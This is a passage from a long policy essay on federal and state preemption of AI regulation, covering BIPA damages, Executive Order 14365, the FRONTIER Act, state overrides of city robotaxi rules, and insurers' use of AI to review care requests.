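Businesses had a strong complaint about per-scan damages, which depended on how often a worker went on shift and had little to do with the harm. A company that stores a worker's fingerprint template exposes her to about the same risk whether she has used the clock ten times or 2,500. The threat of what courts themselves called "annihilative liability" also left small employers little choice but to settle. Business groups made the argument to the Seventh Circuit in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Union Pacific v. Clay Seventh Circuit*.

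The argument for deterrence is that BIPA has no regulator and works only because lawyers find it worthwhile to sue. Under the amendment, a company that has scanned a worker once without consent owes no additional damages for scanning that worker a thousand more times. A company that discovers its mistake could save money by saying nothing, at least until someone sues. Smaller awards also give lawyers less reason to sue small employers, whose workers are the least likely to have a union to bargain for them.

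The loss of deterrence is smaller than it looks for a company that knows it is breaking the law. Continuing after a warning is good evidence of recklessness, which raises damages from $1,000 to $5,000 a person, and each new employee adds another claim. Courts can also order the company to stop scanning and to pay the other side's legal fees. The loss is probably real for a shop with ten employees, whose maximum bill for negligence is now $10,000 plus fees. Allowing a separate recovery for each year of scanning would have kept some pressure on such employers, at a small fraction of the damages *Cothron* allowed.

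## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Companies have used older statutes against BIPA, but since 2025 members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI laws directly. By late November 2026 they had not enacted a statute that does so. Such a statute could open a carve-out in all fifty states at once.

### From a moratorium to a floor

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the clause as a condition on new broadband money, but several Republicans still objected, including Marsha Blackburn, who worried about its effect on Tennessee's law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*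 (2026) recounts.

That November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for a liberal think tank. Congress passed the bill without it. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws while Congress worked on a statute. In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Manatt's summary, *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, describes the framework as covering both where Congress should act and where it should not.

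The three-year preemption draft of June 2026, called the Great American AI Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On July 23, they and two more members from each party introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its federal duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest models reach. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

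On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. The same day, three other House members outlined a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, which one of them, Sara Jacobs, called "a floor – not a ceiling" for states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed expire in early January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

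### What an executive order can do

A president's order can override state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, since the Supremacy Clause does not mention presidential orders. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order because he had no such power. Congress has not authorized any president to set aside state AI laws.

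Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), therefore gives instructions only to federal officials. The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The commerce secretary was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its own statute preempts such laws.

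The task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law invalidates the state's law. The order gives it no new legal grounds. Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Funding conditions can pressure a state without a lawsuit. Under the order, states on the commerce secretary's list lose access to "non-deployment funds", the money not needed to build connections, from a federal high-speed internet program of about $42 billion. Agencies must also consider giving other grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws. But the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, which must state its conditions clearly and may not use them to coerce states. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold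 grants from San Francisco over its immigration policies, because Congress had not authorized him to. In line with that limit, the order applies the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

Federal pressure can work even if a court would reject the condition. In 2026 a Utah bill on the most advanced AI models failed in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, still went on to unseat a state senator.

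In the order, Trump also told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own purchase and use of AI. That instruction applies only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force or the grant conditions, so the order still allows the Justice Department to sue over a state's facial recognition law if it can find a suitable legal theory.

### The dormant Commerce Clause after the pork case

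One theory in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly prevents protectionism, such as a state banning out-of-state milk to help its own dairies.

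In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how much further the limit goes. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law applied equally to California pork, but argued that in practice it controlled farming in other states.

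In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices refused to treat state laws as nearly always unconstitutional when their practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. They disagreed about an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The pork producers lost 5 to 4, but six justices kept some version of the test. A challenger can therefore still win by showing that a state law discriminates against interstate commerce, directly regulates transactions in other states, or imposes a burden that clearly exceeds its local benefits.

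State AI laws seldom discriminate against out-of-state companies. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, falls hardest on California companies, because several of the largest developers are based there. The argument that state laws burden interstate commerce is strongest against rules on how companies train or test a model, since nobody trains a separate model for each state. It is much weaker against rules on features, which companies vary by state, as Amazon did with Ring.

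The argument that a state is regulating transactions elsewhere has had some recent success. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, ruled that the state's limits on generic drug price increases probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause because they reached sales made outside the state. The court later declined to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). A state AI law that covered only products offered to the state's own residents would avoid that problem.

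Restrictions on facial recognition are mostly safe from dormant Commerce Clause challenges. A city acts as a customer when it decides what its own police may buy, and the clause does not limit a government's choices as a customer. Courts also apply BIPA only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, which is why Amazon won its part of the John Hancock case.

### The FTC's accuracy theory

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which applies that ban to AI. The FTC reasons that users expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so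 to comply with a state law. On this reasoning, a state law that requires such deception must give way, because a company cannot follow it without breaking federal law.

The FTC gave the example of Colorado's AI act, which it said appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

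The last step is the weakest. The FTC accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving users by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do. A company that discloses its compliance with a state law could then obey both that law and Section 5, so the two would not directly conflict. The FTC would have to rely on the vaguer argument that the state law is an obstacle to federal goals. But Section 5 does not expressly preempt state law, and states have enforced their own versions of it alongside the federal one for decades.

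A policy statement also lacks the force of law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC framed its statement as guidance rather than a rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its drug labeling rules preempted state lawsuits, partly because the agency had announced that view without seeking comment. The FTC did seek comment, but that addresses only one of the Court's reasons.

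EPIC (2026) objected that companies do not deceive consumers by following a law meant to protect them from AI. The EFF (2026) argued that the FTC's plan would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. If so, the administration's effort to protect AI companies' speech from the states would itself restrict that speech. The FTC's statement was still only a proposal in late November.

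Even a final version would hardly affect facial recognition. The theory applies to laws that change a system's answers, whereas a ban on police use prevents the search and a consent law requires a form first. A state that ordered vendors to equalize error rates across racial groups might face a challenge, but only if complying required making their software less accurate.

### Colorado rewrites its law

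Colorado's 2024 act required companies that developed or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department challenged it in 2026. xAI mainly argued that the First Amendment forbids a state to make a company change what its model tells people. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it pressed companies to treat people differently by race.

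The equal protection claim challenged two parts of the act. The first was liability for unintended differences in outcomes between groups. Federal job discrimination law has included that kind of liability since 1971, and the Supreme Court has never held it unconstitutional, though some justices have questioned it. The second was an exception for using AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The exception was easier to attack because the Court has become hostile to race-conscious programs, but the legislature could have deleted it without repealing the rest of the act.

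No court ruled on either claim. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice to the people affected, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but they do not fully explain it, since Polis had criticized the original act when he signed it, businesses had lobbied against it, and legislators had already postponed it. In July, after the rewrite, the FTC named the Colorado act as its example, though a law that relies mainly on notice gives companies much less reason to alter a model's answers.

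### Minnesota keeps its law in force

Minnesota's legislature voted 132 to 1 in the House and 65 to 0 in the Senate to ban services that let users make realistic fake nude images of real, identifiable people, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps*. Governor Tim Walz signed the law on May 6, 2026. xAI, whose Grok chatbot can edit images, waited nearly three months before suing Attorney General Keith Ellison. It called the law an overbroad, content-based ban on speech, and Minnesota defended the law in court.

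Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31, the day before it took effect, and again on September 4. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reported that Frank found xAI had not shown the immediate and irreparable harm required for an injunction, and that the public interest strongly favored leaving the law in force. He did not decide the First Amendment question. xAI's long wait before suing probably weakened its claim of urgency.

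The company appealed to the Eighth Circuit, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. That court has lately been cautious about blocking Minnesota's AI laws in advance. In February 2026 it declined to suspend the state's ban on election deepfakes during a legal challenge, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

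Of the legal theories, free speech probably has the best chance of overturning a state AI law, because an image or a chatbot's answer looks much more like speech than a price does. The same argument would limit Congress, so enacting an unconstitutional rule nationally would not save it. But it poses little threat to limits on facial recognition. A city police department has no First Amendment right against its own city, and BIPA had already survived Clearview's free speech defense at an early stage.

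### What each proposal would spare

A federal statute could do what the order and the lawsuits have not, and its savings clause would then matter most.

| Proposal | State and local laws it would override | Laws it would spare | Governments' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | General laws that treat AI like other technology; laws that make AI easier to deploy | Not mentioned |
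| Instructions for a bill in Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy | Child safety; most rules on data centers | Spared for states |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | General laws; rules on AI after its release | Outside the override, as a rule on use |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protection of minors | Spared for "State governments" |
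| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Less protective laws in the same areas | More protective laws | Full text not yet published |

The SAFE AI Act outline is closest to the last row, because it would let states adopt stronger protections.

### A police ban, a consent law and a developer law

San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition would have been most at risk from the 2025 moratorium, because it is a local law that limits an AI system and the moratorium had no exception for a government's own use. The city would still have had a good defense. Under *Murphy*, the sports betting case, Congress can preempt state law by regulating private parties, but it cannot give orders to state governments. A federal rule that stopped a city from barring its own officers from using certain software would come close to such an order. The police chief could also have issued the same ban as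 an instruction to staff.

The FRONTIER Act's savings clause protects the power of a state "or political subdivision" to make rules on AI use "by State governments", but it doesn't mention use by cities. The Supreme Court has twice read "State" in a savings clause to include cities, though a court might hesitate to do so here because the same sentence names the two separately. The gap would probably do no harm, because the city's ban puts no duty on an AI developer and so falls outside the override, and another clause protects rules for AI users.

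A state consent law such as BIPA would have faced more uncertainty under the moratorium. Illinois could have argued that BIPA is a general law because it covers simple fingerprint clocks as well as AI systems. Companies would have replied that face scans now depend on AI, and years of litigation would probably have followed. The June draft would not have affected the law's everyday use, though a developer that trained a model on people's face scans might have claimed that BIPA regulated development. The FRONTIER Act removes most of that doubt because it overrides only duties in its three areas and lists privacy laws among the deployer rules that states may keep.

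The clause in the July bill mainly targets state laws on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples, all of which regulate developers of the most advanced models.

The clause may also create a carve-out that its sponsors did not intend. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, imposes federal duties only above the 10^26 threshold, but its override protects any company that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless it only deploys one. A smaller developer would have no federal duty to report a safety incident, and no state could impose a new one. The override could also protect facial recognition vendors. Most of it concerns catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people,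 or of more than $1 billion in damage, but its incident clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. If a state required face search companies to report thefts of their models, Clearview could argue that the act preempts the rule, though a general data breach law would still apply.

Floor preemption would close this gap, since any state rule is more protective than no federal rule. When both governments have a rule, it is harder to tell which is more protective. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act allows $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. If California demanded faster or fuller reports than the federal law, its law would be stricter on reporting but weaker on penalties. A court could compare the two laws clause by clause and keep the stricter parts of each, or compare them as a whole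 and discard one. Companies and states cannot tell which method Trahan intends until the full text appears.

### One national standard or many state laws

The practical argument for a single federal standard is that models cross state lines more easily than most products. A developer that trains a model once must satisfy the strictest state, so one legislature can set the rules for people who did not elect it. Start-ups also have fewer lawyers than large companies to track the differences between state laws. The trade group CCIA, which represents large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, though states enacted only 131 of them.

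CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate is not independent. CCIA also appears to have treated all state AI laws alike, although rules on election deepfakes and model audits would affect adoption very differently.

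One argument for state laws is that Congress has passed no broad AI law of its own, so overriding them early could leave nothing in their place. States have also supplied much of the content of the federal bills. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the June draft as raising leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to national standards. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, it would have had less state experience to draw on. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the June draft had useful provisions on catastrophic risk, including $100 million a year for a federal center that would oversee audits, but that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

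The argument for uniformity is persuasive for rules on training and testing the largest models, because a catastrophe would not be confined to one state and a single audit is cheaper than several. A federal floor would give up some of that uniformity but let states respond if the federal rules prove too weak. Uniformity matters much less for rules on who may use facial recognition on a particular street or at a shop door, because the operator is already subject to the other laws of that place. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals are both about advanced models, so a state that wants limits on facial recognition would still have to write its own.

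## States that overrule cities, with self-driving taxis as the test

Congress has not yet overridden state AI laws, but some states have overridden their cities' rules. Cities get their power from the state, so a legislature can take away their power over AI by statute, as Texas has done for AI in general. It can also give the decision to a state agency, as California has done for self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, which leaves cities with no permit to refuse. Robotaxis are also a good test of displacement because companies announce where their cars run, while police seldom disclose their facial recognition searches.

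### Two Texas statutes

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* created the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. One section of the bill "supersedes and preempts any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a local government adopts on the use of AI systems. The section lists no exceptions, even for a city's rules about its own staff.

Austin's 2020 policy against police facial recognition is a resolution, and the software it covers is almost certainly an AI system under the state act, so the section's wording seems to override it. The wording also seems to override the TRUST Act, which Austin's council passed the month after the state law took effect, wherever the TRUST Act covers AI. The city could answer that it is managing its own employees, not regulating anyone. A state making that argument against Congress could rely on the anticommandeering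 rule, but a city has no similar protection against its own state legislature. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

The act does little to replace the local rules it removes. It restricts government use of AI to identify people by their biometric data without consent, but only where that would infringe a right they already have under other law.

A broader Texas law, the Texas Regulatory Consistency Act of 2023, forbids cities and counties to regulate in eight fields that state codes cover, including business, labor and finance, unless state law expressly lets them. Opponents call it the "Death Star" law. Texas's larger cities have long had home rule, which let them regulate unless the state took that power away. In those fields they now need the state's permission first, much as they would under Dillon's rule. Sylvester Turner, then mayor of Houston, called this "a total reversal"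 of more than a century of practice, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

Houston, San Antonio and El Paso challenged the law. A Travis County judge held in August 2023 that it violated the state constitution, but the state's appeal suspended the ruling and the law took effect on schedule, according to TPR (2023), a Texas public radio network. An appeals court dismissed the case on July 18, 2025. It held that the state was the wrong defendant because private parties enforce the law by suing cities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Survives Challenge to ‘Death Star’ Local Regulation Law* (2025). It also found the cities' claimed injuries too vague. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, according to the National Law Review, and no court appears to have done so since. A city may get a ruling on that question only when a company sues it. The AI act is part of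 the state's business code, so a company that objects to a local AI rule could probably rely on both statutes.

### Who approves a robotaxi

In Arizona, a 2018 executive order and a later statute let a company run cars with no driver once it has certified that they can obey traffic laws and stop safely if something fails. To sell rides, the company also needs the state's ordinary ride-hailing permit. Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017 and required very little of the companies until 2026, when it began requiring them to get authorization from the state motor vehicle department.

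California requires much more. Its motor vehicle department licenses the cars in stages, from testing with a human driver to commercial use without one. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides, also in stages, whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, got permission to test without a driver in 2018 and to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in 2023.

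New York requires a human driver. Anyone testing a self-driving system needs state approval and, in New York City, a city permit. Massachusetts has no law authorizing driverless service and has approved tests partly through agreements with the cities that host them.

The table groups these states with others where Waymo operates. The fleet figures are Waymo's approximate numbers from late 2025, when it had about 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas.

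| State | Start of Waymo's driverless service | Waymo cars, late 2025 | State rules | City's power over approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Phoenix, 2020 | 500 | Light: certification and a ride-hailing permit | None |
| California | San Francisco, 2023; Los Angeles, 2024; San Diego, 2026 | 1,700 | Strict: permits in stages from two agencies | None |
| Texas | Austin, 2025; Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, 2026 | 200 | Light: one authorization, since 2026 | None |
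| Georgia, Florida, Tennessee, Colorado | Atlanta, 2025; Miami, Orlando, Tampa, Nashville and Denver, 2026 | 100, all in Atlanta | Light | Little or none |
| New York | None | None in service | Human driver required | New York City can refuse a testing permit |
| Massachusetts | None | None in service | No law allowing driverless service | Some, over tests |

Waymo served 14 cities after its September launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It admits riders gradually at first, and it opened San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio to everyone on October 14 (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

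Reliable ride counts exist only for California, because the state's utilities commission makes operators report them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that Waymo keeps its current fleet sizes secret. If the national total is near the 4 million a month in Herger's headline, California accounts for about 38% of it.

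### San Francisco's dispute with the state

On August 10, 2023, the utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and General Motors' Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. City officials, who could object at the hearing but had no vote, had asked for a slower expansion with more data. The fire department had logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews.

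Two months later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The crash strengthened the city's case for caution, but a state agency, the motor vehicle department, took Cruise's cars off the streets. It suspended the company's permits that October, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld some of the video. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

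San Francisco sued the commission in December 2023 over Waymo's permit, arguing that the state had approved the expansion without adequate safety standards. No court set the permit aside, and a 2024 bill that would have let California cities write their own robotaxi rules failed. The state has since given local police a small role. From July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must report the notice to the state.

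The city's complaints continued in 2026. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, cites traffic jams on July 4 and cars that malfunctioned in a power outage. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), city leaders have backed a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from neighboring San Mateo County, that would set national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, cautions that the standards would solve the problem only "on paper". In mid-August, about two weeks after Mullin introduced the bill, the commission approved Waymo's expansion to a total of 18 counties.

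### Resistance in New York and Massachusetts

New York City gave Waymo a permit in 2025 to test its cars with a person behind the wheel. Waymo filed 10 reports and met with the city's transportation department more than 20 times (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed letting places outside the city, such as Buffalo and Albany, opt in to driverless pilots, at $1 million per company. She dropped the plan in February 2026 after labor unions, safety advocates and an Uber-funded drivers' group opposed it (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

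Waymo's city permit has since expired, and no company may run a driverless service anywhere in New York State. Two legislators from the Bronx want to ban robotaxis outright. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) lists the mayor and the taxi industry among the opponents in the city. Waymo is now paying for a statewide advocacy group whose board includes a former speaker of the city council and a former head of the state motor vehicle department.

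Tesla has found a carve-out in New York's rules. In September 2026 its Cybercabs appeared in the city with Texas license plates and a person in the driver's seat. Tesla hadn't told the city they were coming. It needs no testing permit because the city's transportation department classes the cars' software as Level 2 driver assistance, meaning that a human must watch the road at all times. Waymo does need a permit because its system is Level 4, which can do all the driving itself. Waymo had gone through the approval process but had no valid permit at the time. However, Tesla isn't carrying paying passengers in New York, and many ordinary cars have driver assistance.

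In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey's office removed a clause legalizing driverless ride services from an economic development bill in spring 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits the removal to labor leaders who had met the state's economic development secretary, including leaders of a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers. Drivers' unions rallied against Waymo again in October (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). Boston councilors proposed in 2025 that every self-driving car carry a human operator while the city studied the technology. The proposal does not appear to have become law, and it would make little difference unless the state authorized driverless service.

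### Did operators go where the rules were lightest?

Uber's move from San Francisco to Arizona in December 2016 fits the definition of displacement almost perfectly. That month, Uber began carrying San Francisco passengers in self-driving cars, with a human at the wheel, but refused to get California's $150 testing permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous because a person had to watch them, much as New York officials now reason about Tesla. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded its cars onto a truck bound for Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. The move did not last, since Uber got a California permit the following March. A year after that, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the state suspended the company's tests.

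The order of Waymo's launches also fits the hypothesis. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix almost three years before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Of the 11 cities it has added since Los Angeles, only San Diego is in a state with strict rules.

However, about two-thirds of Waymo's cars were in California in late 2025, and three of the five service areas it expanded in October 2026 are also there, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). California's permit requirements delayed the service but did not permanently push it elsewhere.

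Market size explains much of this, because many people in the Bay Area and Los Angeles can afford regular taxi rides. But New York City is a larger taxi market than either, and Waymo has no service there. Weather may have favored Phoenix at first, when the cars had more trouble with snow, but after the Denver launch it doesn't explain well why New York still has no service in 2026.

Legal certainty is a better explanation for both cases. California's process is slow, but a company that completes it can operate in San Francisco even if the city objects. In New York, no application process leads to a driverless permit. Waymo seems to value that certainty, since its spokesman told Jefferson that New York needs "a statewide framework". State preemption may therefore have attracted more robotaxis to California than a weaker state law with a city veto would have.

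Tesla's choices look more like a search for light rules. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* that Tesla launched its driverless Cybercab service in six cities in Texas and Florida. Khalifeh's later article adds California to the list. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted in the later article, thinks Tesla's technology "is not there yet". If he is right, strict permits mainly deter companies that would struggle to qualify for them, as they are meant to.

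None of this shows that New York's refusal put more robotaxis in Denver or Tampa. It would have done so if Waymo had been short of cars, but Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. One possible reason is that the fleet had grown faster than demand. New Yorkers who can't hail a robotaxi take a taxi with a driver, so the ban mostly preserves that service.

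### Federal bills on vehicle performance

The federal government has traditionally regulated how manufacturers build cars, while states have licensed drivers and made traffic laws. Self-driving software is both a part of the car and its driver, so both governments can claim authority to regulate it. Federal law preempts a state safety standard that differs from a federal one on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, but no federal standard yet covers automated driving.

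The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) would require manufacturers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a self-driving system is safe enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), states and cities could not prohibit, "in whole or in part", the manufacture or sale of a vehicle that has a safety case. They would keep their traffic, insurance and congestion rules, and their authority over the operation of vehicles where it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the system.

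California's utilities commission could probably still decide who may sell rides. The state motor vehicle department's permits would be more vulnerable, because they depend on how well the software drives. New York could defend its human-driver rule as a rule on operation, and Waymo could reply that the rule bans the car from doing what its makers designed it to do. The bill would also stop states from making manufacturers report serious crashes. State agencies could instead see crash reports in a federal database, but confidentiality rules might keep some details from the public.

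The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* calls the bill the third version of the SELF DRIVE Act. According to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, a House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, 2026, though some news reports attributed the vote to the full committee. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no.

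A highway bill with national rules for driverless trucks has gone further. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 on May 22 (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). It would extend the existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws to automated trucks, but it would not cover robotaxis. Another bill, H.R. 4661, would override state laws that require a driver in commercial vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill*, 2026). Peters and colleagues wrote in June that the committee responsible for car safety had not agreed on the SELF DRIVE Act, and there is no sign that it has since. Like the general AI bills, the SELF DRIVE Act expires in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

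### Uniform state rules or city control of streets

The practical case for state control is that taxi rides cross city limits. San Francisco's airport is in another county, and Los Angeles County contains 88 cities. If each city could set its own standard for the software, one refusal could split a service area. Cities also lack the engineers to judge a driving system, and local taxi businesses have an interest in keeping competitors out, which may hurt riders. Jefferson cites a disability advocate, Rodney Stanford, who complained that some human drivers refuse blind passengers with service dogs. California's data also suggest that safety has not worsened under state regulation. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles there in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard had comparable figures.

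The case for city control is that self-driving taxis cause problems on particular streets. Empty cars add to traffic, and a stalled one can block a fire engine. Waymo has acknowledged that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses loading in Austin. The school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, and Waymo declined. It later changed its software, but no local official in Texas could have ordered it to stop in the meantime. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, raised a similar objection to federal preemption, telling a House subcommittee that some of the proposals would eliminate state and local laws that have long protected road users (Brooks, 2026).

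The argument for uniform rules is strongest for the driving software, since a car should not have to drive differently on each side of a city line. It is weaker for rules about particular places and times, such as a street closed for a fire or a school's loading hours, because a company can add those to its maps. Cities already make such rules for human drivers. A state could license the cars and still let its cities enforce these local limits, which would give cities less reason to want a veto over the whole service.

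## AI in health insurance and the plans state limits cannot reach

More than a dozen states now limit how insurers use AI to refuse care. These limits do not apply to most employer coverage or to any private Medicare plans, because two older federal statutes largely prevent states from regulating either.

### How software reviews requests for care

Insurers often check whether an operation or a nursing facility stay is medically necessary before they pay for it. This check is called prior authorization when it happens before treatment and continued-stay review when it happens while the patient is in a facility. Software can sort requests, approve routine ones or predict how much care a patient will need.

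nH Predict, a program run by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long someone will need care after leaving the hospital. It compares the patient with about six million others in a database, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the program as a support tool for planning care. Nurses and therapists called care coordinators may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to a physician, who reviews the patient's records and decides.

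A physician's involvement does not show how much the software affects denials. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians, so the coordinators largely determine which cases a physician sees. Potter reports that, according to internal documents, the 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the software projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the software's estimate could lead to a denial that a physician signed.

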